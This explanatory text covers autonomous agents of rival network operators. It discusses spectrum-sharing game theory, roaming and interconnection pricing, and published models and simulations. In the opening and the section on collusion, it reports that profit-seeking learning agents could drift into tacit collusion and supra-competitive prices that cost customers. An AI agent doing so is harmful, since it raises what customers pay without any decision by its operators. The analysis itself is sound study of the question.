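# Interactions between autonomous agents of competing infrastructure operators

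## The operators, their agents and what they share

An infrastructure operator is a firm that runs a network, such as a mobile carrier, an internet provider, or a power generator that sells over a shared grid. Operators compete for the same customers but also depend on each other. Mobile carriers transmit on the same or adjacent radio frequencies, serve each other's customers when they travel, and pass calls and data between their networks. Software makes a growing share of operators' decisions, and an agent is software that makes such decisions for one operator without asking a person each time. When two rivals both use agents, each agent responds partly to what the other does. The agents may share resources well, come into conflict, or drift into high prices, even if neither firm planned it.

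### What rivals share

A radio band is a range of frequencies. Two transmitters using the same frequencies in the same area interfere, so each delivers less data than it would alone. Governments sell exclusive licences for most mobile bands, so operators pay the state rather than their rivals. In a recent US auction the regulator offered 200 licences that had been unused since 2014, and IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell’Oro* (2026) reports that up to $3.3 billion of the proceeds will cover borrowing for government programmes. Where several firms have rights to one band, an operator that transmits more takes capacity from its neighbour and usually owes it no compensation. Radio equipment has long managed transmissions automatically and very quickly. A 4G base station decides every millisecond which phone gets which part of its frequencies, and a Wi-Fi router listens for some microseconds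 before it transmits. In dynamic spectrum access, radios choose frequencies as conditions change instead of holding a fixed band.

When a mobile customer roams, they use another operator's network, and their home operator pays the host a wholesale price. The host earns money from capacity that might otherwise be idle, and the home operator gets coverage it did not have to build. But the host can also harm a rival by raising its costs with a high wholesale price, or by refusing roaming and leaving its customers without a signal. People still negotiate the wholesale price, but the phone selects a network automatically, usually within a minute or so, from a priority list that the home operator can update remotely to favour cheaper partners. Operators exchange the technical data needed for roaming in a standard document, IR.21, through a shared online tool. According to the GSMA (2026), the mobile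 operators' trade association, each operator chooses who sees its data, so a roaming partner may get all of it and others only part.

Interconnection is the physical and commercial link over which two networks exchange calls or data. In most countries, the caller's operator pays the other operator a fee to complete a phone call. It can reach the destination network directly or through a wholesale carrier, as Brodsky (2025) describes in *How Do Wholesale Carriers Fit In the Global Traffic Picture?* Internet providers often exchange their own customers' traffic without payment, which is called peering, while a small network pays a larger one to reach the rest of the internet. An operator that lets its link to a rival fill up slows customers on both networks. Routers choose paths by rules that each operator writes, and news of a failure spreads from network to network in seconds or minutes.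 Software compares carriers' tariffs and picks a route for each phone call. People negotiate contracts and arrange new capacity, which takes months.

### Three kinds of agent

A rule-based agent follows instructions that a person wrote, such as "if this cell is more than 80% full, push phones to the next one". Engineers can read the rule and predict the response. A learning agent works out its own rule from results. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, a 2026 review, lists examples from inside networks, such as local data stores that learn when to refresh their content, and vehicles and roadside units that learn where to send computing work. A language-model agent takes a goal in ordinary words, plans the steps and calls other software to carry them out.

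Most learning agents in this field use reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. At each step the agent observes a state (say, what both operators did last round), takes an action and receives a reward, such as profit. In a simple version, Q-learning, the agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. The number estimates all the reward that will follow from taking a in s. After each step the agent corrects it a little:

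Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + δ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The agent usually picks the action with the highest number, but it occasionally tries another at random because it cannot learn about actions it never takes. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn at once, each from its own reward. Mathematicians have proved that a lone Q-learner in a stable environment learns the best policy given enough trials. The proof does not apply to MARL, because each agent's environment includes other learners whose behaviour keeps changing.

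Language-model agents are far slower. In *Tool Use as Action*, Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues (2026) built a prototype of a mobile core network, the part of a mobile network that registers phones and sets up their connections. They told a team of three agents to check whether one function was running and start it if not. The job took 12.8 seconds on average, long enough for a 4G base station to complete nearly 13,000 rounds of scheduling. The language model's reasoning took about 8.5 of those seconds.

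Designers therefore combine different kinds of agent. *Agentic AI for Intent Management and Control in Autonomous Communication Networks* (2026) describes a scheme in which a language model turns the operator's aims into a machine-readable template, an optimizer tunes the control policy to fit, and a reinforcement-learning controller makes the fast decisions. *AI-Native Orchestration in the 6G Continuum* (2026) proposes small language models close to the radio equipment for quick rounds of negotiation, with larger ones at central sites. In such systems, a price war or a truce between operators could start in any layer.

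### How far operators had got by 2026

Operators run many AI agents, mostly under close human supervision. Cameron, in *Agentic AI in telecoms*, writes that AT&T reportedly has more than 400 and SK Telecom more than 2,000. He places working agents in areas such as billing and field maintenance, which don't require real-time network data. Okeleke (2026), in *Agentic AI in telecoms*, a tracker published in August, judges that most operators are still running pilots. TeckNexus' *AI Agents in Telecom*, a commercial survey of 50 operators, found that at 54% of them a person executes every action an agent recommends, while at 42% the agent completes routine work alone and a person handles the exceptions.

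The industry association TM Forum grades networks from Level 0, all manual, to Level 5, fully autonomous. Fixed rules are enough for Level 2, Level 4 requires continuous learning, and only the definition of Level 5 extends to partners' networks. In the 2025 data from IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*, operators rated themselves at 1.9 on average, and 6% claimed Level 4. These self-ratings may be too high. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), an executive of the software firm Blue Planet said that operators publicly place themselves between Levels 3 and 4, but that one very large North American carrier privately admits to being between 1 and 2. Blue Planet sells automation, so it gains when customers feel behind, but the survey average also falls between Levels 1 and 2.

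Some operators automate far more than the low averages suggest. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Network X Americas* reports that AT&T's network chief, Yigal Elbaz, said AI makes about 700,000 changes a day in the company's network; the figure covers all AI, not only language models. Telefónica has agents that forecast congestion and then adjust routing or add computing power on their own, according to PYMNTS's *More Than Half of Telecoms Run AI Agents in Production*. That is hard to reconcile with Cameron's account of agents kept away from live networks, though part of the disagreement is surely over what counts as an agent. In November 2026, TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* reported that Verizon would install an Ericsson controller nationwide as a platform for programs that manage its radio network.

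All of this happens inside single companies, as does most of what the industry calls cooperation between agents. In the project that TM Forum's *A2A-T* describes, China Mobile's agents jointly trace faults across several "domains", which are technical parts of a network, such as radio or transport, rather than separate firms. Puri (2026) warns in *Telecom’s next AI gains will come from agents that work together* that even a single operator's agents may make conflicting decisions. GSMA's *AI Agents and Agentic Protocols for Telecom Networks Whitepaper* (2026) finds existing agent software weak at real-time operation, coordination at scale and working across suppliers.

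In a few products, agents do deal with other firms. Mplify (2026), an alliance of network and cloud companies, announced a demonstration in which agents for connected cars request service quality from Orange's mobile network and capacity from Colt's fixed network at the same time. But the agents act for the cars, and Orange and Colt do not bargain with each other. Products for the wholesale trade in calls and text messages come closer to bargaining between operators. TelecomsXChange, a marketplace, offers a connector for customers' AI assistants. The company says that an agent given only a business goal has found carrier routes, set up interconnections and tested them, and that a buyer's assistant negotiates rates with suppliers. Sellers can let an assistant draft and send replies to buyers. Both sides of a negotiation could therefore use AI, but the company describes no deal in which both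 did. IXC's *VoIP Softswitch AI* (2026) advertises a similar product that reads a partner carrier's rate request in a chat app, changes rates and routes in the switch and confirms, but nothing indicates that the partner also uses an agent.

Routers of competing internet providers have reacted to each other for decades, using simple rule-based software. *Autonomous Organization of Wireless Network Transport in a Multi-Provider Environment* (2005) simulated agents of rival operators that traded network access and spectrum call by call in an international airport. As of 2026, however, no operator appears to have announced a live deal between its own language-model agent and a rival's. The evidence on agents that learn or negotiate therefore has to come mainly from theory, simulation and experiment.

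### Two operators and one band

In a simple example, two operators, A and B, have rights to the same band. Every month, each operator's agent either keeps to its own half or uses the whole band. A half carries 50 units of traffic when one operator uses it alone. If both transmit in it, interference reduces each operator's traffic there to 15 units. The price is fixed at 1 per unit and costs are ignored, so profit equals traffic.

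| | B uses half | B uses all |
|---|---|---|
| A uses half | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 15, B earns 65 |
| A uses all | A earns 65, B earns 15 | A earns 30, B earns 30 |

A earns more by using the whole band, whatever B does. If B keeps to its half, A earns 65 instead of 50, and if B uses the whole band, A earns 30 instead of 15. The same is true for B, so both use the whole band and earn 30 each. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be worse for every player than another possible outcome, and here both operators would earn 50 if each kept to its half.

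Operators meet in the same band month after month, however, and that changes the calculation. A repeated game is the same game played many times by players who can react to what happened before. Suppose that A's agent keeps to its half as long as B's does, and after any breach uses the whole band for good. A breach then earns B 15 extra in the current month and costs it 20 in every later one. Whether this deters B depends on its discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a player values the next round relative to this one. (The δ in the Q-learning formula is the same thing.) B does best to keep to its half if

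15 ≤ 20 (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 20δ / (1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least 3/7, or about 0.43. A's response is retaliation: a costly response to a rival's move that makes the move less profitable. Game theorists call it punishment. It is costly because A, too, drops from 50 to 30. Retaliation without end is also a crude threat, since A's agent may mistake a burst of ordinary noise for a breach. An agent could retaliate for one month and then go back to sharing, but B then loses 20 only once, so deterrence requires 20δ ≥ 15, a discount factor of at least 0.75. The milder the punishment, the more patient the players have to be.

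Agents can also fail when their owners' interests don't conflict. Suppose each owner needs only half the band, no one owns either half, and both agents start in the lower half. Each agent measures interference, finds the upper half empty and moves there. They arrive together, measure interference again and move back. This pattern, in which agents keep reversing their choices because each reacts to the other's last move, is called oscillation. Each move would be correct if the other agent stayed put, and the oscillation would stop if one agent waited.

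### When restraint helps customers and when it costs them

In the table, total traffic rises from 60 units to 100 when both firms show restraint, and the price stays the same. This coordination benefits customers as well as both firms.

Suppose a regulator now confines each operator to its own half of the band, which removes the interference. Each agent either uses its half in full or leaves part of it idle and transmits on only a quarter of the band. The price per unit rises as traffic becomes scarcer and equals 4 − 0.03 × total traffic. If both use their halves in full, they sell 100 units at 1 and each firm earns 50. If both hold back, they sell 50 units at 2.50 and each earns 62.50. Customers then pay 125 for 50 units, when they could have had 100 units for 100. Either firm could earn 87.50 for a month by returning to full use while the other still held back. The threat of retaliation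 again deters this. Here the other firm would return to full use permanently, and that threat is enough if δ is at least 2/3.

An agent with a discount factor of 0.7 can sustain both arrangements. In both, each operator uses less of the band than it could, watches the other and responds to any breach. The arrangements differ in how much traffic customers get and what they pay for it, but an agent that learns only from profit doesn't measure these outcomes.

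Economists call the withholding "collusion". In explicit collusion, rivals agree, by any form of communication, to restrict competition. In tacit collusion, they keep profits above the competitive level without an agreement, because each expects the others to punish a deviation. Competition law treats the two very differently. The more neutral term "supra-competitive" describes prices or profits above the level that one-shot competition would produce, whatever the cause. Prices can be supra-competitive without any threat of punishment, for instance because a learning agent stopped exploring too early.

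The price that one-shot competition would produce depends on how firms compete. In Bertrand competition they choose prices. If their products are identical and each can serve the whole market, they undercut each other until the price equals the cost of one more unit. In Cournot competition they choose quantities, and the market sets the price. Each firm stops expanding while the price is still above that cost, because every extra unit lowers the price of all the units it already sells. With the price formula above, no costs and no limit on capacity, Bertrand rivals end at a price of zero. Cournot rivals carry about 44 units each at 1.33, and a monopolist would carry 67 at a price of 2. A price of 1.33 is therefore normal under Cournot competition, even though it is far above the Bertrand price. Retail tariffs are closer to Bertrand's model because a firm can change them overnight, while network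 capacity is closer to Cournot's because it takes years to build.

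## Repeated-game models of rivals in one radio band

The traffic figures for operators A and B were invented. In *Spectrum Sharing for Unlicensed Bands*, Etkin, Parekh and Tse (2007) calculated such figures from the physics of radio. They asked which sharing arrangements selfish systems would keep to without a regulator in unlicensed bands, where Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and other equipment may all transmit freely. Over the next decade, other researchers extended the model to mobile operators, faulty measurements and incumbents that bluff. All of this work is theory or simulation.

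### Why both systems spread their power

A system here is one transmitter and its receiver. Each system has a fixed amount of power and decides how to distribute it over a band of width W. If system i puts power pᵢ(f) at frequency f, its data rate is

Rᵢ = ∫₀ᵂ log₂ [ 1 + cᵢᵢ pᵢ(f) / ( N₀ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ cⱼᵢ pⱼ(f) ) ] df

The numerator is the strength of the wanted signal at the receiver, and the denominator is the background noise N₀ plus the interference from the other systems. The direct gain cᵢᵢ measures how well system i's own signal reaches its receiver, and the cross gain cⱼᵢ measures how strongly system j interferes with receiver i.

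An extra unit of power raises the rate most at frequencies with little noise and interference. A system therefore puts power into the quietest frequencies first, which engineers call waterfilling because water fills the lowest parts of a vessel first. If every rival spreads its power evenly, no frequency is quieter than another, so the best reply is to spread evenly too. "Full spread", in which all systems use the whole band evenly, is therefore always a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. Etkin and colleagues proved that it is the only one if, for every system, the cross gains from its rivals add up to less than its own direct gain.

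Stronger interference can make it easier to sustain a division of the band. Suppose two equal systems each occupy half the band and the cross gain is at least as large as the direct gain. Each half is then so noisy for the rival that neither system would move any power into the other's half, and the division holds without a threat of retaliation. The division is harder to sustain under moderate interference, when a rival's half is noisy but still worth using.

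Etkin and colleagues illustrate this with two identical systems, each with power P, a direct gain of 1 and a cross gain of 1/4, in a band of width 1 with noise of 1. If both spread their power across the whole band, each gets a rate of log₂[1 + P/(1 + P/4)], which never exceeds log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits per second per hertz, however large P is. If each keeps to half the band, it can double its power per unit of bandwidth and gets ½ log₂(1 + 2P), which grows without limit as P increases. The two rates are equal at P = 4. Below that power, noise matters more than interference, and both systems do better by spreading. Above it, they are in the position of operators A and B, because each would gain from a division that neither would respect in a single round.

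### The trigger strategy and the patience it needs

In the repeated game, Etkin and colleagues give both systems the trigger strategy that A's agent followed. After any breach, both systems spread their power over the whole band forever. The threat is believable because this outcome is an equilibrium of the single round. When one system spreads its power, the other can do no better than to do the same, so neither has a reason to end the punishment alone.

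At power 100, a system that stays in its half of the band gets about 3.83. Waterfilling gives the best deviation. The rival has a power density of 200 in its own half, and a quarter of that reaches the deviator, so the deviator faces noise and interference of 51 there and only 1 in its own half. It puts a density of 125 in its own half and 75 in the rival's, which gives it ½ log₂(126) + ½ log₂(1 + 75/51), or about 4.14. The rival drops to about 1.74 for that round. From the next round on, both get 2.28.

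A breach thus gains a system a little over 0.3 once and costs it about 1.55 in every later round. The discount factor at which the two balance is the critical discount factor:

δ* = (breach − sharing) / (breach − punishment) = (4.14 − 3.83) / (4.14 − 2.28) ≈ 0.17

The threshold depends heavily on power:

| Power of each system | Full spread | Half the band each | Best breach | Critical discount factor |
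|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.95 | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 3.83 | 4.14 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 2.32 | 5.48 | 5.80 | 0.09 |

The gain from a breach levels off at about 0.32 as power rises, while the loss from punishment keeps growing. Strong transmitters therefore need very little patience to share. Operators are probably patient enough anyway. Teng, Guo and Honig (2014), in *Sharing of Unlicensed Spectrum by Strategic Operators*, assume rounds of a few seconds to several minutes and point out that operators care about results over days at least, so the discount factor is very close to 1.

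Two theorems generalise the example. According to Theorem 5, systems can sustain any achievable set of rates in which each gets more than its full-spread rate, if the discount factor is close enough to 1. By Theorem 6, no equilibrium, one-shot or repeated, gives a system less than its full-spread rate.

A system can secure the floor rate on its own, whatever its rival threatens, because the rival's power is limited. Additional interference reduces the rate most where there was little before, so a rival does the most harm by spreading its power evenly across the band. A system that spreads its own power evenly gets the full-spread rate in this worst case and more in any other. At power 100, for instance, it gets 2.28 against a rival that spreads and 4.11 against one that concentrates on half the band.

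The theorems do not determine which of the many possible divisions the systems will choose. Some divisions are very unequal, and a system that gets 2.3 while its rival gets far more still has no reason to break the agreement. Etkin and colleagues assume that an industry standard or a regulator determines the equilibrium. Teng and colleagues expect operators to negotiate it in standards bodies such as 3GPP, which writes mobile network standards. In both models the firms or their regulator set the terms first, and the threat of punishment only enforces them.

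### A system that cannot hurt its rival

The floor also explains why systems of unequal power share badly. Etkin and colleagues pair a strong system of power 10 with a weak one of power 1 and set both cross gains at 1.1. When both spread their power across the band, the strong system gets a rate of 2.53 and the weak one only 0.12. Their standard of fairness is the division that maximises the product of the two rates, which would give the strong system about 2.51 and the weak one 0.72. The strong system does slightly better when both spread than under the fair division, so the weak one cannot hold it to that division by threatening to spread.

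They then change only the cross gains. The gain from the weak transmitter to the strong receiver is now 10, as it might be if the two were close together, and the gain from the strong transmitter to the weak receiver is 0.5. The fair division stays the same because it puts the systems on separate frequencies, where they don't interfere with each other. But under full spread, the weak system now interferes so much that the strong one gets only 0.93. The strong system therefore has good reason to accept the fair division, which gives it 2.51 and gives the weak system its fair share.

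In the first of these cases, the strong system needs only slightly more than its fair share, so the weak one loses about 1%. Etkin and colleagues tested how large the losses can get by giving two systems equal power and varying the cross gains between 0 and 1. With power at a tenth of the noise (−10 dB), many combinations led to some loss compared with full cooperation, but the worst was about 5% of one system's rate. With power at ten times the noise (10 dB), fewer combinations led to a loss, but the worst loss reached 50% when the cross gains were very unequal. Mobile operators often place transmitters on the same or neighbouring towers, which makes their cross gains similar, but an operator with a few indoor cells beside a rival's large outdoor network is in a weaker position.

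### False reports about the radio channel

To calculate a fair division, the systems need to know every gain, and each receiver measures its own. A selfish system could claim to suffer more interference than it does, or send its test signal at the wrong power. Etkin and colleagues propose four checks:

- A transmitter sends a message that the receiver can decode only if the gain is as high as the receiver reported. This exposes exaggeration but not understatement.
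- Several transmitters send at once, at random power levels that the receiver doesn't know, and the receiver must report the total. It can then lie only by scaling all its cross gains by the same factor.
- The systems work out from the gains where every transmitter and receiver must be, and look for contradictions. In a dense network this catches the uniform scaling.
- Other systems decode some of a suspect's traffic to see whether its data rate matches what it was assigned.

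If any system is caught lying, all systems spread their power across the whole band permanently. The four checks cannot detect one lie, in which a system understates its own direct gain and then transmits slowly enough to match the false value. Etkin and colleagues state that this lie brings no advantage under several common definitions of fairness, but they omit the proofs. Their result covers a single liar in a dense network and relies on rivals decoding each other's traffic, which competing operators would probably resist more than sharing the band.

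Simpler rules need less information. Teng and colleagues note that it is hard in practice to measure exactly how a rival distributes its power. If the agreement gives each operator separate frequencies, a monitor only has to check whether the rival is transmitting where it shouldn't.

### When agents misread each other

The trigger strategy assumes that every system sees exactly what the others did. Suppose that in the power-100 example the systems wrongly detect a breach in 1% of rounds and have a discount factor of 0.99. If punishment never ends, sharing breaks down after 100 rounds on average, and the discounted average rate falls from 3.83 to 3.06. If both systems instead spread their power over the whole band for one round and then return to their halves, the rate falls only to 3.81. One round of punishment is enough to deter a breach as long as the discount factor is above about 0.2,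 because the loss in that round is nearly five times the gain from breaching. Etkin and colleagues suggest punishments of limited length for this reason, and Teng and colleagues choose the shortest one that still outweighs the largest possible gain.

Even short punishments waste capacity when nobody has done anything wrong. *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Among Repeatedly Interacting Selfish Users With Imperfect Monitoring* (Xiao and van der Schaar, 2012) presents a scheme that avoids this waste. The users borrow a band from a licence holder, and a local server measures the total interference with some error. If the reading is above a limit, the server broadcasts a distress signal. The users never learn who caused the interference or whether the signal was a false alarm.

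Only one user transmits at a time. Every user computes the same set of indices, which measure how urgently each user needs a turn, and the user with the highest index transmits next. After a turn without a distress signal, the index of the user that just transmitted usually drops and others rise. If there is a distress signal, that user's index stays high, so everyone else waits longer. A user that intrudes on another's turn therefore delays its own next turn by making a distress signal more likely. Nobody jams the band in response, and a false alarm wastes no capacity because it only changes the order of turns.

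In simulations, this scheme carried more traffic than the best punish-and-forgive strategy at every level of measurement error and false alarms that Xiao and van der Schaar tested. It needed a discount factor of about 0.92 to 0.93 as errors grew, and about 0.95 when they allowed false alarms in half of all rounds. The scheme failed when interference between users was very weak, because an intruder could then transmit almost undisturbed during another user's turn and gained too much from it. It also needs a server that all the rivals trust.

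### An incumbent that bluffs

Private information can do more damage than noisy measurement. *Competition in Wireless Systems via Bayesian Interference Games* (Adlakha, Johari and Goldsmith, 2007) studies two systems that don't know all the gains. In a Bayesian game, players lack some facts about each other and act on probabilities. When both systems move at once, full spread is again the only equilibrium in which they use the same strategy. The paper also studies an incumbent that already uses the band and a newcomer that decides in each period whether to enter.

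The newcomer uses power to enter the band, so in the case of interest it benefits only if the incumbent leaves part of the band free. Some incumbents are hardly affected by the newcomer's signal and would always spread their power over the whole band. Others are affected more and would prefer to split the band. The newcomer can't tell which kind it faces.

For example, an incumbent of the second kind with power 100, noise 1 and a cross gain of 1/4 from the newcomer gets 3.33 in one period if the two split the band, 2.23 if both spread and 5.67 if it has the band to itself. If there were only one period, it would split. But if spreading in the first of two periods convinces the newcomer to stay away in the second, the incumbent gets 2.23 + 5.67 = 7.90, compared with 6.66 from splitting twice, so it does better by posing as the tougher kind.

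In a longer game, the possibility that the incumbent is tough is enough to deter entry. Suppose the newcomer would break even in a single period if the chance of meeting a tough incumbent were 50%, and the actual chance is 10%. In the equilibrium that Adlakha and colleagues describe, the newcomer stays out until the last three periods, however long the game is. If it knew that the incumbent preferred to split the band, it would enter in every period and the incumbent would split the band with it.

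The paper concludes that such bands need some regulation. However, the newcomer in its model is unusually easy to deter because it looks only one period ahead. A more patient newcomer might accept a few bad periods to test the threat. The result still matters for agents because an operator could program its software to react aggressively at first contact, and a rival could not quickly learn whether that aggression would last.

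### Changing traffic and new operators

Etkin, Parekh and Tse divide the band permanently, but an operator's traffic changes from minute to minute. Teng and colleagues let operators lend each other frequencies. In every round, each operator reports high or low traffic. If one is busy and the other is not, the busy one borrows a fixed slice of the other's share, and its balance goes down by that amount. The operators don't pay each other money. A limit on the balance stops an operator from borrowing forever.

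Nobody can check the traffic reports, so the scheme has to give operators a reason to report truthfully. An operator that falsely claims to be busy gets spectrum it hardly needs and uses up credit it would need more on a busy day. One that hides high traffic may have to lend spectrum when it is short itself. Operators can see when one of them uses frequencies outside its agreed share, and all of them punish this by transmitting at full power across the whole band for a set number of rounds. Teng and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is an equilibrium if the slice and the length of punishment are well chosen and the operators are patient enough.

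In a simulation with two operators, 100 MHz and strong signals (30 dB), lending brought 400% more revenue than letting both use the whole band without restriction, but only 16% more than splitting it into fixed halves. Most of the benefit therefore comes from avoiding interference, which a simple rule can achieve without any exchange of traffic data.

The same paper models how many operators will enter a free band if each must first pay to build a network. In the equilibrium it constructs, the operators accept newcomers up to a certain number. If one more enters, everyone permanently transmits at full power across the band, and the newcomer cannot recover its investment. In a numerical example with a 100 MHz band, signals 100 times as strong as the noise, and an entry cost of 20 in the paper's units of revenue, this threat keeps the market at four operators. The threat also prevents interference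 among those four, but sixteen operators could cover their costs if the band were divided into equal, separate shares.

Researchers at Aalto University in Finland looked for schemes that require operators to reveal less. *Repeated Spectrum Sharing Games in Multi-Operator Heterogeneous Networks*, by Singh, Koufos and colleagues, models two operators that pool the frequencies of their small indoor cells. When one operator's customer is in a building that only the rival's indoor cells cover, an outdoor cell has to serve the customer, and the indoor cells drown out its signal. The customer's operator can then ask its rival for the favour of vacating some frequencies for a few seconds. Each operator grants a favour if its own loss is below a threshold, and sets the threshold so that favours given and received balance over time. Neither operator discloses its traffic or pays the other.

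When visitors were few, pooling raised the average rate of indoor customers by 80% over separate bands. In an extreme case, with 72% of customers in the rival's buildings, indoor customers still gained about 45%. The median customer of an outdoor cell lost 15%, but would have lost 46% if the operators had pooled frequencies without favours. Some customers can therefore end up worse off even when the averages improve for both operators. Singh and colleagues assumed two similar operators and did not prove that their strategy is an equilibrium of the repeated game, so a cleverer agent might exploit it.

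*Network Resource Sharing Games with Instantaneous Reciprocity* (Hailu, Freij-Hollanti and colleagues, 2016) describes a second Aalto scheme, in which operators don't have to wait for favours to be returned because each must give and receive equally within every round. Each operator submits the division it would like, and a rule agreed beforehand moves the allocation only as far as all the affected operators accept. With two operators, one round of bids is enough to set the allocation, and neither gains by misstating its preference. The scheme doesn't depend on operators being patient or on the threat of later punishment. But an operator that is busy now can't take extra resources and repay them in a quieter hour, and a law or a binding contract has to enforce the protocol.

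### Controlling an outcome alone

An agent can also aim for a fixed result without any agreement with its rival. *An Iterated Game of Uncoordinated Sharing of Licensed Spectrum Using Zero-Determinant Strategies* (Al Daoud, Kesidis and Liebeherr, 2014) considers two providers that decide in each round whether to transmit. A provider using a zero-determinant strategy chooses each move with probabilities that depend only on the previous round, and sets them so that some long-run average is the same whatever the rival does.

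Suppose a provider gets a rate of 1 when it transmits alone and 0.5 when both transmit. It can secure an average of 0.5 by transmitting in every round except the one after it had the channel to itself, because each round at 1 is then followed by a round at 0, and all other rounds bring 0.5. By changing its probabilities of transmitting, it can also set its average to any lower value, which makes sense for a provider that pays the licence holder for every unit of data. But it can't guarantee itself more than 0.5, the rate it gets when both transmit, without the rival's cooperation. This is the same kind of limit as the full-spread floor.

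In games like the one between operators A and B, such strategies instead let an agent control its rival's result. Whatever B did, A's agent could hold B's long-run average at any level between 30, the result when both use the whole band, and 50, the result when both keep to their halves.

### The same threat supports high prices

Etkin and colleagues took the general form of Theorem 5 from the economist James Friedman, who developed it to explain how a few large firms in one market could sustain profits above the competitive level. The formula for the critical discount factor applies to prices as it does to radio power. Only the payoffs change:

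| What the two rivals do | Each earns if both comply | Best breach | Each earns under punishment | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to half the band (power 100) | 3.83 | 4.14 | 2.28 | 0.17 |
| A and B keep to halves to avoid interference | 50 | 65 | 30 | 0.43 |
| A and B leave capacity idle to raise the price | 62.5 | 87.5 | 50 | 0.67 |
| Bertrand rivals both charge the monopoly price | 66.7 | 133.3 | 0 | 0.50 |

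The last row uses the earlier price formula with no costs and no limit on capacity. Two firms that both charge 2 split a profit of 133.3. Either could take nearly all of it for one round by charging slightly less, but competition would then drive the price to zero permanently. In every row the threat is a return to one-shot competition, but customers benefit from the restraint only in the first two rows.

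The conditions that make sharing stable also help sustain high prices. Rivals can do either more easily when they observe each other accurately, respond quickly and can hurt each other about equally. Better monitoring of a shared band therefore helps customers, while the same visibility of prices or idle capacity may cost them money. But spectrum users can openly agree on how to divide the band through a standards body, whereas firms that did the same with prices would be engaging in explicit collusion. Pricing agents would instead have to arrive at restraint through learning or signals, and the theorems prove only that such restraint can last once it exists.

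## Models and evidence on roaming and interconnection charges

In Friedman's model, firms keep prices high because each expects the other to punish a price cut. Networks that carry each other's traffic can also keep prices high by agreeing to pay each other a high rate for every call or gigabyte they exchange, which leaves each with less to gain from undercutting the other. The economists Stennek and Tangeras point out that the law enforces such contracts, so the firms don't need to threaten punishment.

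### The perceived cost of a call

The termination charge is the fee a caller's operator pays the other network to complete a call. Economists call this arrangement two-way access because each network needs to reach the other's customers. Laffont, Rey and Tirole warned in *Network Competition* (1998) that networks free to negotiate the charge might use it to weaken competition. Mark Armstrong published a similar warning the same year, and later put both models into a common form in *The theory of access pricing and interconnection* (2001).

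Two networks with equal costs compete for a fixed number of customers, each of whom joins one or the other. Customers call everyone equally often, so half of all calls leave the caller's network when market shares are equal. Starting a call costs c₀ and completing it costs c₁. The networks first agree on a charge a, which each pays the other for completing a call, and then set their retail prices independently.

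A call within one network costs its operator c₀ + c₁, and a call to the other network costs it c₀ + a. The average is

½ (c₀ + c₁) + ½ (c₀ + a) = (c₀ + c₁) + ½ (a − c₁).

The perceived cost of a call is therefore the true cost plus half the markup on termination. If starting and terminating a call cost 1 cent each and the termination charge is 5 cents, the true cost is 2 cents, but each network acts as if it were 4 cents. The networks pay nothing extra overall, because each receives the markup that the other pays.

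Suppose, for example, that customers pay only per call and make 10 − p calls a day at a price of p cents. Their tastes are spread evenly between the networks, and the most loyal customers would switch only if the rival left them 32 cents a day better off. A monopolist would charge 6 cents a call. If the termination charge equals its cost of 1 cent, competition lowers the price to about 4.8 cents. If the termination charge is 5 cents, both networks set the monopoly price of 6 cents, even though they choose their prices separately.

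Suppose network A then cuts its price to 5 cents. Its market share rises from 50% to 57%, and its retail profit rises from 8 to 8.55 cents a day, averaged over all customers in the market. But its customers now make five calls a day while its rival's make four, so more calls leave A than arrive. A pays a markup of 4 cents on each of these extra outgoing calls. This totals 0.98 cents and reduces its profit to 7.57 cents, less than before the price cut. If termination were priced at cost, A would pay no markup and its profit would rise to 8.55 cents.

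This works only if customers see the networks as different enough. If the most loyal customers would switch for less than about 15 cents a day, A could profitably take the whole market. It would then have no rival network to pay, so no termination charge could keep the price at 6 cents. Stennek and Tangeras also criticise the early models for assuming two networks when most markets now have more. With four equal networks, three quarters of calls leave the caller's network, so the perceived cost includes three quarters of the markup. But each network also faces more competitors.

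### Fixed fees and separate call prices

Most customers also pay a fixed fee, which removes the effect on profits. In Armstrong's account, networks that charge a fee and a single price per call set that price at the perceived cost and compete through the fee. A lower fee attracts customers without making them call more. If both networks charge the same price per call, the calls between them balance even when one has more customers, so a network can grow without owing its rival net payments.

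In the example, a termination charge of 5 cents raises the price of a call from 2 to 4 cents, and each customer brings in 12 cents a day in call profit. The networks compete for these customers until the fee falls by the same 12 cents, from 32 to 20. Total profit stays at 32 cents per customer, but customers are 2 cents a day worse off because they make six calls instead of eight.

Many operators have charged different prices for calls within their network and calls to rivals. Laffont and colleagues analysed this in the second part of *Network Competition*. *Using 'Bill and Keep' Interconnect Arrangements to Soften Network Competition* (Gans and King, 2000) corrected an error in their result and showed that networks that also charge a fixed fee can profit from a termination charge below cost. Under "bill and keep", each network completes the other's calls for free, so in the example customers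 pay 1 cent for calls to the rival and 2 cents for calls within the network.

When the interconnection charge is below cost, calls between networks are cheaper than calls within one. Customers therefore prefer the smaller network, because more of the people they call are on the other one. Each customer a network wins makes it slightly less attractive to the rest, so neither network has much reason to lower its fee. The fee rises from 32 to 40.5 cents a day, and total profit rises from 32 to 36. A charge above cost makes the larger network more attractive, so the networks compete harder for customers.

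| Industry profit, cents per customer per day | No charge | Charge at cost (1 cent) | Charge of 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per call only | 13.9 | 14.6 | 16 |
| Fixed fee and one call price | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Fixed fee and separate call prices | 36 | 32 | 16 |

Armstrong reports that the equal profits in the middle row persist when some customers call more than others, but probably not when the networks have different costs or when high prices lead some people to go without a phone.

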